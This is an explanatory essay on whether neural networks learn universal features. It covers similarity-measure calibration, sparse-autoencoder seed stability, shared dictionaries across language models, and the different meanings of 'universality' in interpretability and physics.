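Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated.

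One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. A widely used measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks' full tables of similarities between inputs, and equals 1 if the tables match up to a change of scale. If both networks' activations were independent Gaussian noise, CKA would be about d/(n + d) rather than 0, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. The nearest-neighbour measure doesn't have this problem, because two lists of ten from 1,024 items share about 1 percent of their entries by chance at any width.

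The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons and two with 32 layers give 1,024, so the highest score tends to be larger for deeper models just by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, which destroys any real relationship, and recompute the score, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. After 200 shuffles they set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

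They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures of overall structure also lost their upward trend, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker **Aristotelian representation hypothesis**, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbours.

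### Larger samples

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this neighbourhood agreement is mostly agreement about broad categories. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the models can reasonably pick different neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for an image model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

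Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection and keeping the number of neighbours at ten. With 1,024 items, the image model's and language model's lists of neighbours shared 1.35 of their ten entries on average. With 15 million items, they shared 0.08. Searching a larger collection does not inevitably cause such a drop, since two image models, or two language models, still shared between 3.5 and 6.2 of their ten neighbours in the larger collections.

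When Koepke and colleagues instead let the list grow with the collection, so that it always held the nearest 1 percent, the agreement between image and language models was stable. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent, so the original experiments measured agreement at this coarse level. The measurements in the two 2026 papers are compatible. Gröger and colleagues showed that the agreement is real, and Koepke and colleagues showed that it is not very local. The word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, at least between images and text.

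Short captions leave out much of what is in a picture, which could explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues tried longer captions, and agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models. They also compared 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer ones did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, though the trend partly continued when they used two tests of basic language prediction.

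Interpretability researchers mostly compare networks that process the same kind of data, and these networks agree closely. Six language models from different families ranked the similarity of captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the models organize text in similar ways, but not that they use the same features, since networks can have matching kernels (the similarities they assign to pairs of inputs) without matching units.

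### Features that change with the seed

Because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers now look for features with **sparse autoencoders** (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where b is a constant and the d's are a dictionary of directions that stay fixed after training. The numbers f depend on the input, and most of them are zero. In the common TopK version, only the k largest stay active. If the method works, each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature of the original model.

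A basic check is to train several SAEs on the same model with different random seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with dictionaries of 8,192 entries. They called an entry stable if both of the other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, and its absolute value is typically about 0.04 for two random directions in this model.

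| Active entries per token (k) | Entries in regular use | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

The stable entries were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64 and 128, so these matches are convincing. The percentages are probably somewhat high, because all the runs saw the same training data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose had earlier tested the much larger Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of features were shared between two seeds.

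The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched those of the large one. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activations well even when many of its features would change with more training data.

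Ghosh and colleagues also prove conditions under which the features should agree. The main one is identifiability, which means that all the best dictionaries for a given model are the same apart from the order of their entries. Training must also get close to a best dictionary and use enough data. If two quite different dictionaries describe the activations equally well, more data will not make the runs agree.

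There is some evidence that subspaces can recur even when the individual directions within them differ. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. In 2015, Li and colleagues reported the same pattern for units.

In these experiments the language model stays the same and only the SAE changes, so the disagreement can't come from differences between language models. This disagreement also affects any comparison of two models. If two SAEs trained on one model share 30 percent of their features, then a 25 percent overlap between two different models would suggest that the models are very similar, although someone who expected a perfect match would see it as strong evidence against universality.

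### Does joint training find shared features or impose them?

Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids having to match separate dictionaries. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is supposed to mean the same thing in all four.

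The training procedure pushes the models towards agreement in two ways. Half of the time, it adds up the four models' scores for each entry and activates the same top entries in every model. It also trains the entries computed from one model to reconstruct the activations of another. The resulting dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1 percent for separate SAEs. Its entries correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as entries from separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards.

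These correlations could be a product of the method. If the procedure activates the same entries in all four models, those entries will be active together regardless of what the models have in common. Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested each model using only its own encoder to select the entries. An earlier method called SPARC produced the highest correlations when the entries were selected jointly for all the models. When each model's encoder selected them separately, SPARC explained 25 percent of the variance for Gemma-3 instead of 63 percent, and its correlations fell below those of SharedSAE.

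Testing one model at a time rules out the crudest kind of imposition, but training has still taught each encoder to activate entry 17 when the others do. The test shows that the property behind entry 17 can be read from each model's activations, but a model may contain readable information that it doesn't use as a feature of its own.

How well a shared dictionary reconstructs the models' activations is another clue to whether they have the same features. Suppose model A has separate features p and q, each rarely active, while the rarely active features of model B are p + q and p − q. A dictionary with entries for p and q can describe B, but it needs two active entries where one entry for B's own feature would be enough. Since the number of active entries is limited, using A's features to describe B should make the reconstruction worse. The shared dictionary explains only about 3 percent less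 than separate dictionaries do, so it can't be describing any of the four models in a very unnatural way.

The seed experiments weaken this argument. If many different dictionaries describe a model almost equally well, joint training can pick one that suits all four models, even though separate training would have led to different ones. Comparisons of separate SAEs therefore probably underestimate how much models share, and jointly trained SAEs probably overestimate it. Ognev and colleagues rightly claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

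The most informative experiment attaches new models after training. The dictionary stays frozen and only the new model's encoder and decoder change, so the new model can't influence which features the dictionary contains. Reconstruction was still nearly as good as with a dedicated SAE. This is better evidence that the features already existed in the new model, although its encoder also learns to match the choices of the original models. A useful control would be to attach a network with random weights and see how much worse the reconstruction is.

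Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space for five language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The space represents each text as an ordinary list of 3,072 numbers, not with a sparse dictionary. Training pulls the models' codes for the same text together, so here too some of the agreement is by design. But simple classifiers trained on four of the models to detect properties such as toxicity or refusal worked almost as well on OLMo, which was added later with adapters fitted on unlabelled text. Applied unchanged, they had an average score of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original four (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

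Kim and colleagues selected their models in advance, however. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent, and they kept only the high scorers. This was sensible for building a practical tool, but the excluded models are the most interesting for the universality hypothesis because they are possible counterexamples.

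### The four questions for neural networks

The hypothesis doesn't specify which systems it applies to. Olah and colleagues wrote of "models and tasks" without limiting either, but the tests cover four copies of an image network, about 100 small networks on one kind of mathematical task, five copies of GPT-2, and a handful of language models that researchers knew or expected to be compatible. Comparisons of features between language models stop at about 7 billion parameters. Only the comparisons of similarity between inputs include larger models.

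How much networks share depends on which networks and which parts of them are compared. Early layers of image networks share many single units, but the GPT-2 copies share only a few percent of their neurons. The group-composition networks use the same algorithm but with different features. Language models match closely in which texts they represent as similar, while image and language models match mainly on broad categories. The evidence on feature directions is the hardest to interpret, because the dictionaries researchers use to find them vary from seed to seed.

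Nobody has derived from a limit or a mechanism that networks learn the same features. Huh and colleagues' arguments about tasks and model size are plausible, but similar training data is a simpler explanation, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Chughtai and colleagues come closest, since mathematics determines the possible features for their task, but the theory doesn't predict which of those features a given training run will use.

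Strong universality is easy to refute, and Chughtai and colleagues refuted it for their task with networks that differed only in their seeds. The general hypothesis is much harder to refute, because a researcher can always blame a failed match on the method. A testable version would name the models, the layers and the matching rule in advance. It could claim, for example, that two models' features match at least 90 percent as often as the features from two SAEs trained on the same model. Any pair of the named models that fell short would refute it.

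## Which sense interpretability writers mean

When interpretability researchers call a feature universal, they nearly always mean that it recurs in separately trained networks. They usually explain this convergence claim with comparisons from biology. Other writers use statistical physics for calculations, as a plan for future tools, or only as an analogy.

### Parts that recur

In the glossary of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues define a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks". The word "reliably" allows exceptions, so the definition is about how often a feature appears. A universality class in physics is stricter, because every member has the same critical exponents.

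Olah and colleagues mainly draw a comparison with cells. If the cells of every species had completely different organelles and proteins, they argue, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and might concentrate on a few important species. Interpretability researchers would be in the same position if features did not recur across networks. Olah and colleagues would regard it as extremely strong evidence for universality if a new feature were discovered in an artificial network and then found in a brain. Some neuroscientists suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a case. Their essay mentions neither universality classes nor the renormalization group.

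In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah uses "motifs" for patterns that repeat within one network and "universality" for structure that repeats across networks. He mentions statistical physics once, in a list of fields that study a subject at large scale. He contrasts these fields with mechanistic interpretability, which he groups with particle physics and molecular biology and calls "extremely microscopic".

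This sense of universality is almost the reverse of the physicists'. Water and carbon dioxide belong to one universality class although their molecules differ, and the class is useful because a physicist can ignore the molecules. For Olah, universality is useful because the small parts recur, so work on the features of one network carries over to the next. The equivalent claim about fluids would be that they all contain the same molecules. Features are arguably like the physicists' large-scale quantities, since each summarizes many weights and the weights differ between networks, but researchers don't find features by repeatedly averaging over weights, the way blocking turns small-scale couplings into large-scale ones.

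### Two meanings of "strong"

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide the hypothesis into strong and weak versions, as Chughtai and colleagues do. In the strong version the features and circuits themselves recur, while in the weak version only the principles behind them do. Bereska and Gavves suggest that universality could come from networks' built-in tendencies towards certain solutions or from "natural abstractions", concepts that any thinking system would arrive at because of how the world is.

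In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a much larger review, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the same two labels differently. They use weak universality to mean that networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality to mean that networks' internal representations approach one canonical form. They list recurring features as evidence for the weak version. For the strong version they rely mainly on representational similarity scores, and they report that recent studies found those results fragile.

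The same pair of networks can fit one strong version of universality and be evidence against the other. The two networks described earlier have the same colour and shape units but with the ranges swapped. Their features match, so they fit the strong version in Bereska and Gavves's review. But the objects that are most alike in one network are not the most alike in the other, so their similarity score would be evidence against the strong version in the newer review. A reader told that strong universality has little support therefore needs to know which version the writer means.

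The choice matters because both reviews use the hypothesis to judge how far findings will generalize across models. Barez and colleagues expect detailed findings to transfer more readily between models if the strong version is true. They warn that if only the weak version is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalize to others. Neither review refers to universality classes when it defines the hypothesis.

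### Critical phenomena as an analogy

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging that resembles the branches of mechanics in physics. They list "universal phenomena" as one of five kinds of evidence for this. In a table that pairs each kind with examples from physics, they put "common inductive biases and representations across models" beside critical phenomena and renormalization group flow. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

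They count three things as universal:

- **Performance.** Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images if they have the same computing power, data and training recipe. Image generators built on the two designs even produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.
- **Statistics of data.** Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies in many languages follow a power law called Zipf's law.
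- **Representations and weights.** Networks with different seeds, widths, designs or training data often have similar ones.

All three are claims about convergence, but they concern different systems. The first is about what networks do, and it doesn't imply the third because networks can do the same thing with different units. The second is about datasets and would be true even if nobody had ever trained a network. Simon and colleagues connect the three by suggesting that the shared structure of data may explain both why one training method works on such different tasks and why the resulting representations are alike.

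Simon and colleagues draw two conclusions from this. Behaviour that many systems share should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, so it should have a description simpler than any one of the models. And if the insides of networks mostly reflect their data, then people who study networks may be studying the data and, in the case of language, something about themselves. Both conclusions are conditional, and Simon and colleagues add that nobody fully knows how far the convergence extends, and that it depends on the measure of similarity.

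Besides the entry in the table, a footnote describes the renormalization group as a technique that makes precise the idea that most details "wash out" as one zooms out. The paper gives no coarse-graining step, fixed point or exponent for shared representations, so the comparison is an analogy.

Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability will become the biology of deep learning and their own approach its physics. Some physicists who work on language models draw the contrast more sharply. They compare the search for features and circuits to cataloguing species, and would rather look for regularities that hold in every model, perhaps even a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics. Here "universal" means little more than "true of all models", and they offer the thermodynamic law as an example of the kind of principle they want, without a formula. One objection is that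 a single quantity averaged over millions of parameters may be useless for safety, because it might hardly change even if one rhyming sentence made a model ignore its safeguards.

### Convergent evolution

In the same footnote, Simon and colleagues offer a second analogy, convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive organ. In this analogy, networks correspond to species, training to natural selection, and the data and task to the environment.

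The two analogies explain similarity differently. Under renormalization, the differences between two fluids fade at large scale, whether or not the shared behavior is useful. In convergent evolution, lenses recur because they form images well. By the evolutionary analogy, we should expect networks to agree where the task leaves few good options and to differ elsewhere.

Human and octopus eyes share a design but are wired differently. In humans the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot, while in octopuses the fibres run behind the cells and there is no blind spot. The two eyes are a fair analogy for weak universality, and for the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, which shared an algorithm but not the representations it used. It would be hard to draw this analogy from the renormalization group, which has no place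 for a function that two different mechanisms serve.

Biologists don't call a similarity between species convergence if the species inherited it from a common ancestor. Bereska and Gavves cite similar brain structures in different species as evidence for universality, but some of those similarities may be inherited. Two copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random seed also have something like a shared inheritance, because they have the same design, training procedure and training text. They are more like siblings than like an octopus and a human. Finding the same feature in networks with less in common is better evidence that the task itself produces it.

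### Renormalization as a research programme

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose building interpretability tools on the renormalization group, rather than using physics only as an analogy. They want a principled way to decide which details an explanation can leave out, but state that they don't claim networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

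Greenspan and colleagues distinguish coarse-graining done by the network from coarse-graining done by the researcher's tool. For example, an image generator that learns to remove noise can detect only the overall composition when the noise is strong, but can detect textures and edges when it is weak, so the noise level acts as a scale. With the researcher's tool, a small sparse autoencoder may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues think a good tool would match its resolution to the finest structure that the network has learned.

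Interpretability writers most want **separation of scales**. It would guarantee that changing only the neglected details can't shift a chosen quantity, such as a measure of dangerous behaviour, by more than a known amount ε.

Suppose X = 3a + 0.01b + 5bc, where a, b and c are features and c is almost always 0. On ordinary inputs, changing b by 2 changes X by only 0.02, so a tool could reasonably drop b. On the rare input where c = 1, the same change moves X by 10.02. A test of average behaviour would miss the error caused by dropping b on such inputs, which a guarantee would have to rule out.

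Greenspan and colleagues don't expect universality to hold for networks in general, and they see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that universality classes depend on. If it did hold for some family of models, they write, the important features and their order of importance should not change wildly after small changes in the data, the initialization or the architecture. This criterion is close to Kadanoff's test, in which a physicist adds a weak interaction to a magnet and checks whether the exponents stay the same, and it is much nearer to the physical sense than the definitions in *Zoom In* and the two reviews. But applying it requires a notion of scale that suits networks, which Greenspan and colleagues think researchers have yet to discover.

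### Renormalization as a calculation

Some researchers do calculate with the renormalization group. Peraza Coppola and colleagues used it to study learning curves, and *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies it to pruning. A winning ticket is a small part of a network that, when trained alone, does as well as the whole network in the same number of training steps. To find one, researchers train the network, delete the smallest weights, train what remains and repeat. Tickets found for one task often work for related tasks, and Redman and colleagues call this universality.

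By the definitions used here, that is a modest capacity claim. The surviving connections stay the same while training adjusts their weights to suit each task, just as a program adapts a universal machine to its target. Redman and colleagues write that tickets may perform "universal computations", by which they mean computations useful for several tasks. None of the evidence concerns Turing universality.

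Their explanation of the transfer is a convergence claim. They treat each round of pruning as a coarse-graining step in which activations correspond to spins, weights to couplings and the loss to the energy. Directions in the space of weights that grow from round to round are relevant, and those that shrink are irrelevant. If two models have the same relevant directions, a ticket should transfer between them, and a researcher might predict this without running the transfer experiment. Different relevant directions would not rule out transfer. In line with the theory, they found that large image networks with transferable tickets changed in similar ways under pruning.

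They also prove that pruning meets the three formal conditions for a renormalization step: the rule can't assign negative weights to new arrangements, the weights must add up to 1, and the rule must respect the symmetry of the system. This result is weaker than it sounds, because any rule that turns each old arrangement into exactly one new one meets the first two conditions. Pruning also removes couplings and generally keeps the units, whereas blocking removes spins and usually creates new couplings between the ones that remain. The measured growth rates are more interesting than the proof, because predictions based on them could turn out to be wrong.

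### Universal features across universality classes

Bachtis, Aarts and Lucini (2020) use two senses of "universality" in one sentence of *Mapping distinct phase transitions to a neural network*. They write that the features a network learned from the Ising model are "sufficiently universal" to identify phases in other systems "irrespective of the universality class".

A convolutional network learned to tell ordered from disordered arrangements of the two-dimensional Ising model from examples with couplings below 0.41 and above 0.47, on either side of the critical value of 0.441. It was then tested, without further training, on arrangements from Potts models and φ⁴ theory. In a Potts model, each spin takes one of q values, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when their values match. In φ⁴ theory, each point of the grid holds a number that can vary continuously. For every Potts model from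 q = 3 to q = 7, on a grid of 128 by 128 points, the network's classification switched between ordered and disordered close to the exact critical coupling, ln(1 + √q).

These systems don't share a universality class, so class membership can't be what transfers from one to the next. The exponent β is 1/8 for the Ising model, 1/9 for q = 3 and 1/12 for q = 4. For q ≥ 5 the transition is abrupt, so there is no such exponent.

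Bachtis and colleagues call a feature universal if it responds identically to inputs from different systems. Among 64 units in one of the network's later layers, they found that the same units were strongly active for ordered arrangements, whichever system the arrangements came from. Disordered arrangements produced a different pattern, which was also consistent across systems. This claim is about one network and many physical systems, while the claim in *Zoom In* is about many networks. The units probably respond to something simple that ordered arrangements share in all these systems, such as large areas where the values agree.

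They located the transition using the universal features, but needed exponents to find out which class φ⁴ theory belongs to. For this they used the transferred network only to label arrangements as ordered or disordered, and then trained a fresh network on those. They estimated γ/ν at 1.78 ± 0.07 from how fluctuations in the new network's output grew with grid size, and ν at 0.99 ± 0.34 from how the critical point shifted with grid size. Both estimates are consistent with the exact values for the two-dimensional Ising class, 1.75 and 1, which identifies φ⁴ theory as a member of that class.

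### Classes of datasets

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for shared structure in the weights of image networks. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions in the image, and it also combines channels, which are the outputs of different units in the previous layer. Guth and Ménard found that every layer after the first combines positions using the same small set of spatial patterns. The set was the same for three filter sizes and three datasets, even when they trained the network on random labels. When they froze these patterns and trained only the channel weights, the network recovered most of its performance.

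Channel weights are harder to compare, because each network mixes its channels differently. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations of two networks for the same input x. Guth and Ménard found the rotation A that brings Aφ(x) as close as possible to φ′(x). A unit with weights w in the first network's next layer then corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second. Guth and Ménard compared the covariance of the weights across a whole layer and didn't try to match single units.

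Before comparing, they removed what the random starting weights could have produced, using a cutoff from random-matrix theory. In a layer with equal numbers of input and output channels, noise alone gives eigenvalues up to about four times the initial variance, so they counted only larger ones as learned. The method thus relies on a limit theorem, although "universal" in the title refers to something else.

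Networks trained on separate sets of image classes learned similar covariances over a range of layers. The similarity faded towards the output, where each network has to separate its own classes. Networks trained on random labels learned a different solution, whose similarity to the ordinary one was about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is what a random rotation would give and 1 is about the most that a finite number of units allows. However, networks trained on two different sets of random labels learned solutions similar to each other.

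Guth and Ménard conclude that their measure can "define universality classes of datasets", and they suspect that the class depends only on the amount of label noise. A class here is a group of datasets that lead to similar weights, and its definition involves no renormalization, fixed point or exponent.

Similarity alone doesn't sort things into classes. Suppose three datasets each produce one main weight direction, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine similarity is 0.77 between the first and second and between the second and third, but only 0.17 between the first and third. If sharing a class required a similarity of at least 0.7, the second dataset would belong with each of the others, but the first and third wouldn't belong together. Fixed points avoid this problem because a system at criticality flows to only one of them. Guth and Ménard's two groups are far enough apart to be unambiguous,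 but datasets with 20 or 50 percent random labels might fall between them.

| Text | What is the same | Across which systems | Sense | Use of physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features and circuits | Image networks and tasks | Convergence | None |
| Olah | Structure that repeats across networks | Neural networks in general | Convergence | An example of a large-scale science |
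| Bereska and Gavves | Features and circuits (strong) or principles (weak) | Networks trained on similar tasks and data | Convergence | None |
| Barez and colleagues | Representations (strong) or algorithms (weak) | Networks trained on similar tasks | Convergence | None |
| Simon and colleagues | Performance, data statistics, representations | Networks and datasets | Convergence | Analogy |
| Greenspan and colleagues | Important features and their order | Small variations within a model family | Convergence, if it holds | Research programme |
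| Redman and colleagues | Surviving connections; relevant directions | Related tasks; pruned networks | Capacity; convergence | Calculation |
| Bachtis and colleagues | Responses of hidden units; critical exponents | Physical systems shown to one network; members of a class | Convergence, in two senses | Subject of the study |
| Guth and Ménard | Weight covariances | Image datasets | Convergence | Borrowed term; random-matrix cutoff |

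## Inferences that pass from one sense to another

An argument equivocates when one of its terms changes meaning between a premise and the conclusion. Five arguments about neural networks do this, either with "universal" or with a related term such as "irrelevant". Writing out every premise makes the change easier to see.

### "Networks share features, so they form a universality class"

1. Separately trained networks learn many of the same features.
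2. A property that recurs in systems with different details is universal.
3. Systems with a universal property form a universality class.
4. So neural networks form a universality class.

The meaning changes at premise 3. In premise 2, "universal" only means "recurring", and in that sense hearts are universal among mammals. The members of a universality class share their exponents because they flow to the same fixed point under repeated coarse-graining. Research on features has so far produced none of the four things that support such a claim in physics:

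| What a physical class has | The situation for learned features | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed coarse-graining | Proposals based on depth, kernel modes and pruning, which give different flows | A procedure that gives matching results when different groups apply it |
| A limit | Theorems for wide random networks, but none for learned features in general | Evidence that differences between networks' features shrink at a steady rate as the networks grow |
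| A number predicted in advance | A candidate exponent for weights, but none for features | A derivation, and correct forecasts for networks that nobody has trained yet |
| A rule for membership | None | A criterion based on design and data, which researchers can apply before training |

The coarse-graining is the hardest to supply. Greenspan and colleagues say a researcher would have to specify a set of features, a notion of scale that separates fine features from coarse ones, one or more quantities to preserve, and a tolerated error. The procedure should return a smaller set of features, their order of importance, and a bound on the effect of everything it dropped. Rescaling is also a problem. Physicists rescale units of length, but the numbers inside a network have no units, and nobody knows what principle should replace units.

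*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) tries to fill the gap by treating training itself as a renormalization transformation. It proves that, under this correspondence, neural networks can extract the same large-scale features as the renormalization group. The proof assumes that the data follow the extension of Landau's free energy that physicists use for critical points. Physicists already know how to coarse-grain such data, but we have no such formula for photographs or text.

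In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) calculates the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N for a layer with weight matrix W and N rows. In many well-trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues falls off as λ^(−α), and the best-performing networks often have α close to 2. If α is exactly 2, each tenfold range of eigenvalues contributes equally to their sum. If α is 3, each range contributes a tenth as much as the range below it, and if α is 1.5, about three times as much. Martin interprets α = 2 as marginal in the renormalization-group sense and proposes that layers with α below 2 overfit.

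This claim is about a shared number and can be tested, unlike most comparisons with physics. But Martin describes the value of 2 as an empirical finding with supporting arguments, and the layers he studies need not all approach the same fixed point. The exponent also contains no information about features. Rotating a layer's input directions leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so two networks could both have α = 2 and respond to entirely different things.

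In defence of the inference, physicists recognised universality before they could explain it, since Guggenheim's plot came 26 years before Wilson's theory. That makes a universality class of networks a reasonable conjecture, but Guggenheim already had data from eight fluids on one curve. The equivalent for networks might be a single curve that shows, for several designs, how the share of matching features depends on size.

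### "The class exists, so architecture and seed don't matter"

1. Networks of a certain kind belong to one universality class.
2. Within a universality class, microscopic details are irrelevant.
3. A network's architecture and random seed are microscopic details.
4. So researchers can ignore architecture and seed.

The word "irrelevant" changes meaning here. In premise 2 it describes a deviation that shrinks under coarse-graining near a particular fixed point, whereas in the conclusion it means "unimportant". Water and carbon dioxide belong to the same universality class, but an engineer who treated them as interchangeable would get the critical temperature wrong by 343 degrees.

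Irrelevant details also leave corrections to the power laws, and Lesne explains in *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* that a finite system may never reach the universal regime. Suppose a deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time the length scale doubles. A magnet 10⁸ atoms across allows about 27 doublings, which leaves 0.3 percent of the deviation. A simulated magnet 1,000 spins across allows ten, which leaves 11 percent. If we took depth as the scale, a network with 32 layers would allow five, which would leave 33 percent.

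A system can also appear to belong to the wrong class. Lesne's example is random quantities whose distribution has a heavy tail up to a large cutoff. Their variance is finite, so their sums must eventually approach the bell curve. But sums of a moderate number of terms follow a Lévy law, because they include few, if any, values near the cutoff.

Premise 3 also has a problem, because a network's architecture can determine its universality class. In the theory of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, replacing tanh with ReLU changes the network's class.

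The inference works when someone specifies which quantity it concerns. In the four copies of an image network that Li and colleagues trained, the random seed had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on individual units in the deeper layers. Greenspan and colleagues point out more generally that a feature can be relevant to one class of behaviours and not to another.

### "Networks can approximate anything, so they will converge"

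1. Neural networks are universal approximators, so a large enough network can represent the best solution to a task.
2. Training moves large networks towards the best solution.
3. There is only one best solution.
4. So large networks will converge on the same features.

The argument moves from a claim about capacity to a claim about convergence by using "solution" in two senses. In the first two premises, a solution is a function from inputs to outputs, but in the conclusion it must be a set of internal features. Universal approximation doesn't justify this step, because a family that can represent every function usually has many ways to represent each one, like the two ReLU networks that both compute x.

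Simon and colleagues make a serious attempt to repair premise 3 by citing theorems on identifiability, the question of whether the best solution determines the internal representation. For several common training objectives, and under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, networks at the global optimum have matching representations.

Trained networks only come near the optimum, though. Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes language models. They proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations, and that models arbitrarily close to the best possible score can still have dissimilar ones. They also observed this in networks trained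 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

For example, suppose two models are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. Model A gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "truck" 10⁻¹², and model B does the reverse. The divergence between their predictions is only about 0.000014. But if each model scores labels by comparing an internal vector for the picture with a vector for each label, A's picture vector fits "dog" far better than "truck", and B's does the opposite.

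Nielsen and Marconato then defined a different distance between models, under which close models do have similar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Greater capacity may therefore make representations more likely to converge, as Huh and colleagues suggested. That would be a finding about training, since the approximation theorem is compatible with representations converging or not.

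### "Networks are Turing-universal, so they can learn anything, or nobody can understand them"

1. Transformers are Turing-universal.
2. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation.
3. No general procedure can predict what a Turing-universal system will do.
4. So a transformer can learn any task, and nobody can understand a trained one.

The two conclusions fail for different reasons. In premise 2, "can" means that suitable weights or a suitable prompt exist, whereas in "can learn" it means that training will find them. Great capacity also makes learning harder in one respect. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions that assign yes or no to every input. After 1,000 examples, 2^1,047,576 of these functions remain possible, and exactly half of them give yes for any new input. A learner that treated all the remaining functions equally could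 therefore do no better than guess. To learn well, a network must favor some functions over others, and universality doesn't supply that preference.

The claim about understanding rests on confusing a machine with the program it runs. Premise 3 rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but some programs are still easy to understand. For example, a universal machine can run the three-rule table that swaps 0s and 1s, and a reader can work out what that table does in a minute. A trained network is one particular set of weights, and some networks may be as easy to understand as that table while others are impossible to understand.

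The argument is better when it concerns prompts, however, because a language model's prompt can serve as a program and users choose it after training. If a fixed transformer is universal, like the one Qiu and colleagues constructed, then for any computable output, some prompt makes it produce that output, at least in encoded form. Any guarantee that it will never produce a certain output, whatever the prompt, would therefore be false.

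Deployed models with a finite window are not universal, so a guarantee of this kind could be true of them. Checking it by trying every possible window would take far too long, but only because there are so many of them. A random lookup table with as many entries would take just as long to check, although it performs no interesting computation. Interpretability researchers hope that trained networks have enough structure to allow a faster check.

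### "Similarity scores agree, so the features agree"

1. Two networks have a high representational similarity score.
2. Networks with a high score represent the world in the same way.
3. Networks that represent the world in the same way have the same features.
4. So the two networks have the same features.

In premise 2, representing the world in the same way means placing the same inputs close together, but in premise 3 it means having the same internal parts. Some of the apparent agreement also disappears after calibration against chance, and Simon and colleagues warn that the agreement "depends crucially on the chosen comparison metric".

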